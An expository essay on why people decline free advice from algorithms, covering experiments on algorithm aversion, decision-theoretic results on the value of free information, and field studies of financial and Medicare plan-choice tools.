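# Why People Decline Free Advice from Algorithms: Experiments, Explanations and the Theory of Rational Information Use

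## What counts as refusing free advice?

Computer programs now give advice on many decisions, such as which route to drive, what price to charge and whether to approve a loan. Often the advice is free and people are free to ignore it. Some choose not to look at it, or look at it and carry on as before. Psychologists mostly study this as algorithm aversion and economists as information avoidance, though the two terms do not always refer to the same behaviour. Both groups find it odd, because standard decision theory implies that free information never makes a careful decision-maker worse off.

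*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a small online experiment in which people answered six hard questions about films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Before answering each question, they could click to see an AI system's answer for free. In the version with money at stake, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents, and "I don't know" changed nothing. Participants in that version clicked for 4.53 of the six questions on average, so they passed up the advice about a quarter of the time. When no money was at stake, participants clicked for 5.27.

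The people who skipped the click did not make a mistake, so the unopened offers are not evidence of irrationality. The researchers had picked obscure visual details because the AI system nearly always got them wrong. With money at stake, people who could consult it were right 16% of the time, against 27% for people who could not. The experiment is useful because its layout makes it easy to see how many different things "using the algorithm" can mean.

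### Consulting, following and delegating

*Consulting* means choosing to see the advice, which here means clicking. *Following* means making or changing a decision in line with advice already seen, for example typing "red" after seeing that the AI's answer is "red". *Delegating* means letting the algorithm make the decision. Marcoccia and colleagues did not offer this option, but they could have included a box that reads "submit whatever the AI answers and pay me accordingly".

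A participant might click out of curiosity, see "blue", remember the film and type "red", consulting the advice without following it. Another might never click, yet follow an answer that appeared on the screen unasked. In a further experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the answers without waiting for participants to ask. With no money at stake, the share of "I don't know" responses dropped from 35% to 1% and the share of right answers from 27% to 7%, as one would expect if many people typed in the wrong answers they were shown. Someone who would never tick the delegation box might still read every answer and use most of them.

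The same people may use advice when it is shown to them but fail to get it when that takes effort. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants on a university course played city managers who had to forecast things like the number of applications to a grant programme. When a recommendation from a "personal AI" appeared automatically, their forecasts moved a little over half of the way towards it, about as far as they moved for a human expert. In later rounds they had to type a code under time pressure to see the personal AI's recommendation. With ten-character codes, the attempt rate was about 42% and the rate of successful access was only 20 to 30%, and 20 of the 69 never saw the optional advice. Because typing a code takes effort, this should not count as refusing free advice. Still, a researcher could have classed these participants as willing users or many of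 them as refusers, depending on which rounds the researcher looked at.

People can also adopt an algorithm and then not follow its advice. In the pricing experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), many participants adopted an algorithm that recommended prices but often overrode it, especially when following it looked costly, such as after a competitor had undercut them.

*Algorithm Aversion*, the 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that named the phenomenon, measured delegation by having participants tie their bonus for a run of forecasts entirely to a statistical model or entirely to a human. Logg, Minson and Moore offered a similar choice in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), and 66% of participants chose to stake their bonus on a model's estimate over their own, before seeing either. In another of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a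 photograph and then saw an algorithm's estimate, and the average participant moved only 45% of the way to it. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is strange that most people would hand over the whole decision while the average person who saw the advice moved less than halfway. Logg and colleagues suggest that people can endorse an adviser and then fail to act on the advice because they are attached to their own first judgement.

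Studies usually measure one of the three decisions and report it as a general attitude. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that two groups of forecasting studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether feedback on past results turns people against algorithms. One group had asked people to choose a source, while the other had measured how far they moved towards advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people forecasting world events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but that these preferences had no effect on how much the advice persuaded them. Persuasion depended instead on how far the advice lay from their own view and how confident the adviser was. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and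 cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people first asked for advice from a source of their choice and then revised their forecast. Again, they had clear favourites when asking for advice, but the source made no difference when they revised.

A cleaner design randomises how people receive the advice. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States went through four decision scenarios. Some had no AI advice, some had to click to see it, some saw it by default, and some saw a version that encouraged them to reflect. By comparing such groups, a researcher can separate failure to open advice from failure to use it.

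### How far does a person move?

For numerical judgements researchers have a standard measure of following, the weight on advice. The participant gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

In the photograph task of Logg and colleagues, participants guessed the weight of a stranger who weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was 163. A participant who first guessed 183 and settled on 178 after seeing the advice would have a weight on advice of (178 − 183) / (163 − 183) = −5 / −20 = 0.25. Staying at 183 would give 0, moving to 173 would give 0.5, and switching to 163 would give 1.

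Some answers fall outside that range. If the participant reacts against the advice and goes up to 187, the formula gives −0.2; if they overshoot to 158, it gives 1.25. Logg and colleagues follow the usual practice and reset such values to 0 and 1. This is sensible when the first guess is close to the advice, because with a gap of one pound, a trivial three-pound revision gives a weight of 3 or −3. When the first guess equals the advice, the formula is undefined. An average can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 may describe a group in which everybody goes halfway, or one in which half the people ignore the advice and the other half copy it.

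The measure works only for numerical answers. When people choose between options such as a red uniform and a blue one, researchers can instead count how often they switch. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants made a choice, then saw the prediction of an algorithm with a stated accuracy of 85%, and could switch whenever the two disagreed. A $5 bonus depended on the final choice in one of the 50 rounds, drawn at random. Both measures show only how much people follow advice, not whether they would have asked for it, because the advice appears on the screen regardless.

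### When is advice really free?

Advice is free if it has no price, takes almost no time to get and read, and can be ignored. The last condition is the most demanding, because it requires that a person who has seen the advice still has every option they had before, on the same terms. The choice that Dietvorst and colleagues offered does not meet it, because participants who picked the model could not overrule a forecast that looked wrong. Those who turned the model down were refusing to delegate, which a sensible person might do while still wanting to see its forecasts.

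Experimenters can easily overlook the time that free advice takes. In *Is it auto or manual?*, a conference abstract about a task with moving dots, people had an aid that was right 70% of the time, and its recommendation loaded after a delay. When the experimenters cut the delay from 2.8 seconds to 1.8, people more often examined the recommendation and then disagreed with it. A small fee also changes behaviour. In the 2025 forecasting experiments on hybrid advice, people who had to pay asked for advice more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask.

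People may also decline free advice because of how taking it would look to others. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers whose choice to follow or override an algorithm reveals something about their ability. In the model, low-skill workers would forecast better by following the algorithm, but they sometimes override it to avoid looking low-skilled. A similar concern may have affected the experiment with the 85% accurate algorithm. Its instructions described a video call at the end, camera on, in which a member of the research team would reveal whether the participant had earned the bonus, so participants may have cared how their final choice looked as well as whether it was right.

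Going against advice can also carry a penalty, even when the advice is free. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who skips a test that the algorithm recommended. If the patient turns out to be ill, the doctor is worse off than if the algorithm had made no recommendation. In the model, this extra loss arises when the decision-maker takes the risky option against a safe recommendation and the outcome is bad.

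The extra loss might come from a hospital's lawyers or only from the doctor's own regret. If private feelings could make advice costly, no one could ever refuse costless advice, because any refusal would count as proof of such a feeling. It is therefore better to define "costless" by the terms of the offer, meaning money, time and what other people will do or think. The recommendation's effect on the person's own feelings is then a possible explanation of the refusal that experiments can test.

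The film experiment comes close to meeting that standard. Clicking was free, participants didn't have to wait for a live system because the answers were pre-recorded, and they could type whatever they liked afterwards. The only remaining burden was the few seconds it took to click and read, which may matter to someone doing a short online survey for thirty pence and a chance at ten cents a question.

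### Avoiding information or just not bothering

Economists have a stricter term, active information avoidance, for turning down information on purpose. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) apply it only when a person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if access were free.

The awareness condition excludes anyone who never noticed the button. The access condition is harder to check, because most information takes at least some time to get. Someone who skips an expensive medical test may dislike the expense, may not want to know the result, or may not want to know and welcome the expense as an excuse. One way to tell is to make people pay to avoid the information, which rules out expense as the reason. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could give up $10 to avoid learning the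 results of a herpes test, and 16% did so for the more serious of two strains.

Golman and colleagues also don't count it as active avoidance when people skip information merely to save mental effort. Economists call this rational inattention when the person has judged that the information isn't worth the effort of processing it. A tired participant who skips the AI's answer to finish the survey faster has declined the advice without actively avoiding it.

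Both conditions are necessary, but they don't show that the person had anything to avoid. A fan who already knows the colour of the uniform has no use for the AI's answer, so it isn't puzzling if they skip it. A refusal is interesting only when, as far as the person could tell, the advice could have improved the decision. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, reports a clearer case of avoidance. Participants acting as lenders, whose bonuses depended on repayment, asked for an AI's predictions of who would default but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers.

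### Averse compared with what?

Algorithm aversion means using an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, or using it less than an equally good or worse human source. Researchers often switch between these two definitions without saying so. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020) uses the first, defining aversion as reluctance to use algorithms that are imperfect but superior. Algorithm appreciation, the supposed opposite, is defined only by comparison with a human source. It means that people give more weight to the same advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from a person. In the photograph task, all participants received the same advice, 163 pounds, and gave it a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labeled as a person's.

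Logg and colleagues ran another experiment in which the yardsticks conflict. They told 671 participants either that the advice came from one person, drawn at random from a pool of 314, or that an algorithm had produced it from the estimates of all 314. If everyone's guess is about equally good and the errors are independent, the most accurate answer gives every guess equal weight, including the participant's own. The best weight on an average of *n* other people's guesses is then *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one person and 314/315 for 314 people. Logg and colleagues treat 314/315 as 1, so participants should have dropped their own guess altogether.

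| Source of advice | Actual weight | Best weight | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm using 314 people's estimates | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.66 |

The same behaviour can count as appreciation or aversion, depending on the yardstick. These participants appreciate algorithms by the human yardstick, since they moved further in response to the algorithm's advice than to the person's. But the accuracy yardstick classes them as averse to the algorithm, and more so than to the person, because they missed far more of the improvement its advice could have given them.

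The two yardsticks can also disagree in the opposite direction. A participant in the film experiment might disregard the AI's wrong answers but accept the same answers from a friend. This is aversion by the human yardstick, because the participant trusts the AI less than the friend. By the accuracy yardstick, the participant is right to disregard the AI and would be wrong to believe the friend.

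## Why should a rational person never refuse free information?

The film fan who already knows the colour of the uniform can read the AI's answer and still type the one she had in mind. Statisticians and economists have turned this point into a theorem. Someone who can see advice for free, and can ignore it afterwards, should expect to do at least as well as she would without it, and better if there is any chance that the advice will improve her choice.

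### A question with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a right answer wins £10. A person is 60% sure of A. She knows that an algorithm picks the right answer 80% of the time, whether that answer is A or B. Its errors are unrelated to her reasons for favouring A. On her own she answers A, which gives her a 60% chance of £10, or an expected £6.

To see what the advice adds, imagine 100 such questions. A is right on 60 of them, and the algorithm recommends A on 48 of those and B on the other 12. B is right on the remaining 40, and the algorithm recommends B on 32 and A on 8.

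| Advice | Questions | Wins if she answers A | Wins if she answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 48 | 8 |
| B | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| All questions | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Without the advice she has to choose the same column for every question, and the better column gives her 60 wins, or £6 a question. With the advice she can choose the better column in each row, which gives her 48 + 32 = 80 wins, or £8 a question. The advice is therefore worth £2 a question. All of that gain comes from the 44 questions on which the algorithm disagrees with her, where switching raises her wins from 12 to 32.

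Now suppose she is 90% sure of A. The algorithm recommends B on 26 questions in 100, and A is still right on 18 of those 26, so she should stick with A. She wins 90 times in 100 with or without the advice, so it is worth nothing to her but does no harm. If she delegated the decision to the algorithm, she would win only 80 times, which would cost her £1 a question on average.

If someone is at least 50% sure of A, the advice is worth £10 × (0.8 − her confidence) until her confidence reaches 80%, and nothing from there on. It is worth £3 to someone who is 50% sure and 50p to someone who is 75% sure. Above 80%, the theorem gives her no reason either to look or to avoid looking, so refusing does not violate it.

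### Good's proof

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. He was criticizing the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, the probability that a horse will win given a little evidence is as correct as the probability given a lot, so it is hard to explain why a gambler should bet according to the second. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof, which generalizes the table above.

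Let *j* stand for the possible choices and *k* for the possible pieces of advice. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the expected payoff from choice *j* when the advice is *k*, multiplied by the chance of getting advice *k*. These are the entries in the body of the table, up to a change of units. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side is what a person expects to gain if she sees the advice before choosing, and the right side is what she expects to gain if she chooses first. The left can't be smaller, because after seeing the advice she can still make the choice that was best without it, and she changes it only when something else is better. The two sides are equal when the same choice is best, or tied for best, whatever the advice is.

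Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, draws the result as a graph. For the two-answer question, such a graph plots the value of the person's best answer against her probability that A is right. It forms a V, falling from £10 at 0% to £5 at 50% and rising back to £10 at 100%. The algorithm's advice will move the 60% person up to 86%, with a chance of 56%, or down to 27%, with a chance of 44%. The weighted average of these two beliefs is the 60% she started from. At 60%, a straight line joining the two points on the V is at £8, while the V itself is at £6. The £2 gap is the value of the advice to her. The advice will move the 90% person to 97% or 69%. Both points lie on the same arm of the V, so the line joining them runs along that arm and there is no gap.

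Others proved this before Good. Skyrms found a version in an unpublished two-page note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, and Torsell traces another to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Leonard Savage proved it again in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of sample information in their 1961 textbook. Good added a reply to a possible objection, that the proof covers only gathering new evidence and not using evidence a person already has. He answered that looking up what one already knows is itself an observation, so the same argument applies "provided that the cost is negligible". By this reasoning, someone who reads a recommendation and then deliberately ignores it is refusing free information, just as if she had never opened it.

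### Better for everyone

Good's proof concerns one person making one decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is better than another for everybody, whatever they believe and whatever is at stake. He called one source more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it could achieve any pattern of expected losses possible with the other.

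He then showed that a source passes this test if adding noise to it can reproduce the other source. If a person rolls a die each time the 80% algorithm makes a recommendation, and reverses the recommendation when she rolls a six, she gets advice that is right 70% of the time (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6). So she can do anything with an 80% algorithm and a die that she can do with a 70% algorithm. If she tosses a coin instead and reverses the recommendation on heads, the advice is right half the time, which is the same as no advice. Any source of information, however poor, is therefore at least as good as none.

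In 1951 Blackwell proved the converse, that a more informative source can always imitate a less informative one, but only for two possible states of the world. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein extended the result to sources with finitely many outputs, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

The converse matters for algorithms because a single accuracy figure does not settle which one is better. Suppose one algorithm always recommends A when A is right, but recommends B only half the time when B is right, and another has the opposite pattern. Someone who is 60% sure of A will be right 80% of the time by following the first algorithm and 70% by following the second. For someone who is 60% sure of B, these figures are reversed. An algorithm can even be accurate without helping anyone. If A is the answer to four questions in five, an algorithm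 that always recommends A is right 80% of the time, but its advice is the same whatever the right answer is.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The argument holds only under several conditions. Considering the advice must take no time or effort. The person must know how accurate the advice is and be able to ignore it. Her preferences must satisfy expected utility theory, which means that she judges each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Her beliefs must not be pleasant or painful in themselves, and nobody else may react to what she chooses to learn.

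Skyrms adds further conditions. Getting the information must not change the world or the person's options. In a film he cites, Costello has to keep a match dry for a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to make sure it works. The person must also be certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best option by her new probabilities. Skyrms's counterexample is a prisoner who expects a villain to implant a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he learns.

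In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people have good reasons to doubt their own updating, and that someone who doubts it can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. For example, the person who is 90% sure of A might think there is a one in five chance that she will give in and follow the algorithm whatever it recommends. With the advice she expects 0.8 × £9 + 0.2 × £8 = £8.80, and without it she expects £9, so she should not look. Her worry is plausible, since people in the film quiz did much worse when the AI's mostly wrong answers appeared on the screen without their asking.

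Self-doubt of this kind is a reason to refuse advice only for people who are more confident in their own judgment than in the algorithm. Someone who is 60% sure of A would win 80% of the time even if she always followed the algorithm.

The theorem concerns what a person should expect given her own beliefs, so in the film quiz "knowing the accuracy" means having an estimate of it. If she thinks the algorithm is right 80% of the time and it is really right 40% of the time, she will follow it and win less often than she would have alone, but looking was still reasonable. She doesn't need an exact figure either. If she thinks the algorithm's accuracy is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, she should treat it as 80% for a single question.

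The case for always using free information can fail when a person can't put any probability on the algorithm's accuracy. Grünwald and Halpern show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that ignoring relevant information can be better when a person's uncertainty is represented by a set of probabilities. In the two-answer question, suppose she is 60% sure of A and thinks the algorithm's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. Whether it recommends A or B, the probability that A is right could then be anything from 0 to 100%. Statisticians call it dilation when a person's uncertainty widens whatever she learns.

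If she is cautious and judges each option by its worst case, then before looking she can count on £6 from answering A. After looking, neither answer guarantees her anything, and the best she can secure is £5, by tossing a coin to choose between them, so she would rather not look. A person who settled on a single best guess for the accuracy would never face this problem, so whether it excuses her refusal depends on whether one thinks a rational person must have such a guess.

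Skyrms gives one more exception, from a dispute about what decisions are. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by how good the news would be that you had taken it. In Newcomb's problem, a tester who is good at predicting people has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box. She would presumably refuse a free look inside it, because after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. The case depends on someone predicting the choice, so it has little bearing on ordinary advice.

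### Giving up expected utility

Expected utility theory relies on a condition called independence. If a person prefers one gamble to another, she should still prefer it when she must first win the same preliminary lottery to play either one. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) notes that people systematically violate independence in experiments, and shows that anyone who does will sometimes turn down free information.

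To illustrate his argument, suppose a person prefers £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £40, but prefers a 20% chance of £40 to a 25% chance of £30. Neither preference looks foolish. But the second choice is the same as the first, except that the chosen option is played only with a one-in-four chance, so the two preferences together violate independence.

Suppose that she has to choose between the 20% and 25% gambles, and that a friend who already knows whether she has cleared the hurdle offers to tell her before she chooses. If she accepts and hears that she has cleared it, she will take the certain £30, which she prefers at that point. Accepting therefore amounts to a 25% chance of £30. If she declines, she can choose the 20% chance of £40, which she likes better. So she asks the friend not to tell her, even though she does not fear the truth. Wakker also concludes that, given some standard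 background conditions, only a person who satisfies independence will accept free information in every situation.

Such a person doesn't always refuse free information. Sobel (1989) pointed out in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"* that Wakker's case has one hurdle for both gambles. If each gamble had a separate hurdle and the friend revealed both results, she would take the £30 whenever its hurdle was cleared, and otherwise the gamble on £40 if that hurdle was cleared. This would give her a 25% chance of £30 and a further 15% chance of £40, against a 20% chance of £40 if she stayed ignorant, so she would probably want to know the results.

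Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, narrows the exception further. He proves that people who violate independence will never refuse *perfect* information, which removes all uncertainty, as long as they satisfy a weak dominance condition. Roughly, replacing every prize in a gamble with one that is at least as good must not make the gamble worse. In the example, a friend who knew everything could tell her whether she had cleared the hurdle and whether the gamble on £40 would pay. She would then have a 20% chance of £40 and a further 5% chance of £30, which is better than the 20% chance of £40 alone. An algorithm's advice is hardly ever perfect, so Schlee's result can't rule out people refusing it.

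Schlee also reports a reply by the economist Mark Machina. Wakker assumes that once the person is past the hurdle, she chooses as if it had never been there. Machina thinks she could instead stick with the gamble on £40 because it was part of the plan she liked from the start, and then the friend's news would do her no harm. But she may not be able to keep to a plan she no longer prefers.

None of this explains why someone would refuse advice on the two-answer question. The only outcomes are £10 and nothing, so anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize and does not mind how the news reaches her should want the advice, whether or not she satisfies independence. Unusual attitudes to risk can matter only when there are at least three outcomes. The film quiz had three when money was at stake, because "I don't know" was a safe option between winning and losing ten cents.

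### Feelings and other people

Wakker accepted that people have other reasons to avoid information, such as fear of bad news, a wish to escape responsibility or dislike of the effort, but he left these out of his analysis. Kelsey, in the same set of commentaries, challenged him with two cases. In one, a person declines a cancer test because a positive result would stop her buying medical insurance. Kelsey thought this did not undermine the argument, because the result changes what she can do afterwards. Golman and colleagues make a similar allowance when they describe the standard view that people should never avoid valid information unless ignorance gives them a strategic advantage.

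Kelsey's other case worried him more. A person might carry a gene that will kill her at about 40. She declines the test because she does not want to live with the knowledge, even though it would not change anything she does. Wakker replied that if the result affected neither her actions nor her utility, she should be indifferent. He suspected that the knowledge did change how good her life would be, in which case the model should include it among the outcomes.

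The problem with this reply is that private feelings can excuse any refusal, and Wakker conceded that readers might find his argument circular. Irving LaValle, another commentator, favoured redefining outcomes to include feelings such as regret. Wakker sympathised but took seriously Machina's worry that such outcomes would become intractable. The practical answer is to state in advance which feelings a model includes and then check whether they predict anything else.

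Painful beliefs are also not enough to make a person avoid information. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues discuss why in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (2021). A person who updates correctly expects her beliefs to stay the same on average. Suppose that the person who is 60% sure of A takes pride in having thought of it, and that her pride rises and falls in proportion to her confidence. The advice has a 56% chance of raising her confidence by about 26 points and a 44% chance of lowering it by about 33, so on average her pride stays the same. For her to dread the advice, bad news must hurt more than equally strong good news pleases, or news must affect her in some way other than by changing her confidence. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues propose that news draws attention to a belief, so a person who dislikes thinking about a question will avoid hearing more about it.

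### When attention has a price

The theorem covers information that takes no effort to get, but even in the film quiz people had to click and read for a few seconds. They could win or lose ten cents, so if the quiz had used the two-answer question, the algorithm's advice would have been worth only four cents to the 60% person, perhaps too little to justify the effort.

Rational inattention turns this trade-off into a theory of how much information a person chooses to take in. Christopher Sims launched much of this work with a 2003 paper. He and many later economists measure the amount processed as mutual information, which is the average reduction in a person's uncertainty, counted in bits. The algorithm's advice carries about 0.27 bits for the 60% person and is worth £2 to her. If she had to read all of it or none, she would read it as long as each bit cost her less than about £7.50. For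 the 90% person it carries about 0.1 bits and is worth nothing, so she skips it if reading it costs her anything.

Rational inattention can be tested even though nobody can see how much attention costs. Without a test, any refusal could be explained by a high cost. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out exactly which patterns of mistakes are consistent with the theory when the cost can take almost any form. Their test needs more than a list of choices because, as Caplin (2016) explains in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive. The experimenter therefore has to record how often a person gives each answer when A is right and how often when B is right.

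Caplin and Dean's test has two conditions. One, called "no improving action switches", requires that a person could not have done better by answering B every time she answered A. If she answered A on 50 questions and B was right on 30 of those, she would have gained ten wins by answering B on all 50. She could have done so without learning anything more about any question, so no cost of attention can explain her choice. Someone who never opens the advice and always answers A passes this condition easily, because A is right on 60 questions in 100.

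The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares decisions with different stakes. Suppose the person who is right 60% of the time without advice opens it when the prize is £10 and declines it when the prize is £50. Her expected winnings are 0.8 × £10 + 0.6 × £50 = £38. If she had opened the advice only for the £50 question, they would have been 0.6 × £10 + 0.8 × £50 = £46. She would have read the advice once either way, so if reading it takes the same effort on both questions, that effort cannot justify her choice.

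There is a hint of this pattern in the film quiz, where people opened fewer of the AI's answers when money was at stake than when it was not. This suggests that something other than the value of the advice drove the clicks. It does not refute rational inattention, because the comparison is between different versions of the quiz, and people with nothing to lose may have clicked out of curiosity.

If a person passes both conditions, we can also use her choices to estimate her cost of looking at the advice. If she skips the advice when the prize is £10 and opens it when the prize is £20, looking costs her between £2 and £4, because the advice is worth £2 at the lower prize and £4 at the higher one.

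### A refusal that would count

We can infer very little just from the fact that a person declined free advice. Her confidence in her own answer may be higher than the algorithm's accuracy. She may doubt that the algorithm is accurate or that she could resist its advice, or she may not think the answer is worth the seconds it takes to read.

An experiment could rule out most of these explanations. Researchers would ask people how sure they were before offering the advice, tell them the algorithm's accuracy in a way they believed, and look only at those whose confidence was lower than that accuracy. These people would gain even if they followed the algorithm blindly, so fear of being swayed would not justify a refusal. The prize would be all or nothing, to rule out unusual attitudes to risk as an explanation, and nobody else would learn what they had chosen.

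Effort is harder to remove, but researchers can charge people for refusing, as in the herpes-test experiment. Rational inattention can explain why a person leaves a recommendation on the screen unread, but not why she would pay 50p to keep it off the screen, unless an unread line of text is itself a nuisance. To check for that, researchers could also offer to remove an equally long line of irrelevant text. If people paid more to remove the advice than the irrelevant text, neither the theorem nor rational inattention could explain the difference without an assumption about how the advice makes them feel.

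Refusing to follow advice calls for a different test. Once the 60% person has read a recommendation of B, she should be 73% sure that B is right. If she still answers A, the researcher needs to ask what she now believes. If she says that A is still more likely, her choice fits her beliefs, but she has given the advice too little weight or does not trust its stated accuracy. If she says that B is more likely but answers A anyway, with only the £10 at stake, she is choosing what she believes is the lower chance of winning it. The effort of reading the advice can't be the reason, because she has already read it.

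## How often do people decline to look at free advice?

In 2009 one of Germany's largest brokerages picked about 8,000 of its active customers at random and offered them free investment advice. About 5% accepted. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012), in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, found that the investors who most needed the advice were the least likely to get it.

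*Good Financial Advice* (2011), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the offer in more detail. The recommendations came from a commercial portfolio optimiser, a program that looks for the mix of investments with the best expected return for its risk. It did not favour products that paid high commissions. Following the recommendations would have cut German shares from 52% to 31% of the investors' portfolios and moved much more money into index funds.

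The brokerage charged no fee for the advice, waived commissions during the study and ended the service automatically, so customers didn't have to remember to cancel it. They only had to give up some time. The researchers mention no accuracy figure, and it is hard to see what one would mean, since a portfolio isn't right or wrong in the way a quiz answer is.

The customers who accepted were more likely to be male, and were older, richer and more financially sophisticated than the rest. Customers whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept, although they had more to gain. Most of those who accepted ignored the recommendations completely, and more than a third traded against them, buying securities that the program had not recommended or selling ones it had advised them to keep. In slides about the study, Hackethal and Inderst (2015) report that 220 out of 400 implemented the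 advice. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that most ignored it, unless the two accounts measure implementation differently, but they agree on how few people accepted.

### Why 95% might have said no

The customers had not asked for advice. The brokerage sent an e-mail to the mailbox inside each customer's account, then phoned those who didn't react. Someone whose broker calls to offer free help might well expect a sales pitch. The researchers note that advisers often steer small investors towards products that earn the adviser a commission, and that investors who take such advice tend to do worse. Customers had no easy way to tell that this offer was different.

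Distrust alone doesn't justify refusing free advice, but it lowers what a customer can expect to gain, perhaps so much that the advice isn't worth a phone call. She might also worry that a persuasive adviser would talk her into something, and Neth thinks this kind of self-doubt can make refusal rational.

The researchers suggest that the size of the task may have put people off, since following the advice in full meant turning over 75% of the average portfolio. This could explain why people who saw the recommendations did not act on them. It is a weaker explanation for the 95%, who had not seen the list and so could not know how long it was. But they might have guessed, and a customer who knows she will never overhaul her portfolio gains nothing from reading a plan to do it. Trading itself did not put these investors off, since they were already turning over about 70% of their portfolios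 every year.

Some customers may also have had an adviser already. The researchers cite a survey in which more than 80% of German retail investors said they consult one before investing. And the brokerage did not offer a comparison group the same advice from a human, so we can't tell from the 5% figure whether customers objected to an algorithm. They may not even have thought of the advice as coming from an algorithm, since they heard about it as an offer of financial advice.

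### Help with choosing drug insurance

Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested an online tool for choosing a plan under Medicare Part D, the American programme that subsidises prescription drug insurance for older people. Private insurers sell the plans, and members can change theirs once a year. In California they had 22 to choose from.

The tool imported each person's prescriptions from their medical records and estimated what every plan would cost them. One version also scored each plan out of 100, combining the estimated cost with the government's quality rating, and marked the top three as recommended. A second version showed the costs and ratings without the scores. A control group got only a reminder and links to public resources.

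In the autumn of 2016 the researchers mailed invitations to 29,451 patients of a Californian medical group and wrote again to those who did not reply. Anyone who took part and completed a final questionnaire would get a $50 gift certificate. Only 1,185 people, or 4%, enrolled.

Even with the gift certificate, enrolling took effort, so this was not a pure test of whether people want free advice. Patients had to go online, check their eligibility, give consent, fill in a survey and prove their identity. The researchers also could not tell from the medical records who had the right type of plan, so some of the 96% were not eligible. On the other hand, the patients were richer and more comfortable with computers than most people on Medicare, and Bundorf and colleagues expect uptake in the wider population to be even lower.

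Refusal was much rarer among people who had enrolled. About 80% of those with access to the tool logged in when it became available. The other 20% did not, although they had completed enrolment and the advice was a few clicks away. They didn't yet know which version they would see, and the invitation did not include an accuracy figure for the tool.

In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. Access to the version of the tool with scores raised that by 8 percentage points and increased the average saving in expected costs by $94. For people who logged in, the estimated effects are 10 points and $116. Those who switched after using this version moved to plans with expected costs $595 lower than those of their old plans. The version without scores raised switching by only about one point, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

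Bundorf and colleagues found that, among people with access to the scores, those who logged in were 27 points more likely to switch than those who did not. Their experiment shows that using the tool caused only 10 of those points. The other 17 must come from differences between the two groups, so the people who logged in were already more inclined to switch.

The researchers had to predict how patients who never enrolled would have responded to the tool. They used the trial data to train a statistical model that estimated how strongly a person would respond, based on traits such as age, sex, neighbourhood income and use of online medical records. They then applied it to all 29,451 patients. The model predicted that patients who never enrolled would have been 3 to 4 points more likely to switch in response to the tool than those who did, and would have saved nearly 50% more from the version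 without scores.

This result is less certain than the uptake figures. The model learned from about 1,200 volunteers, and the researchers could not formally rule out that the tool affects everybody equally. Applying the model to people who did not volunteer also assumes that a 78-year-old who rarely goes online but volunteers for a study of an online tool will react like a similar 78-year-old who threw the letter away. That seems doubtful, since the second person could easily find the tool too confusing to be useful.

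Bundorf and colleagues offer two explanations for why the people with the largest predicted gains stayed away. These tended to be patients who rarely used their online medical records, so they may have correctly judged that the tool would take them a lot of effort. Or they may have underestimated the benefit, for example because they did not realise that another plan would cover their drugs more generously.

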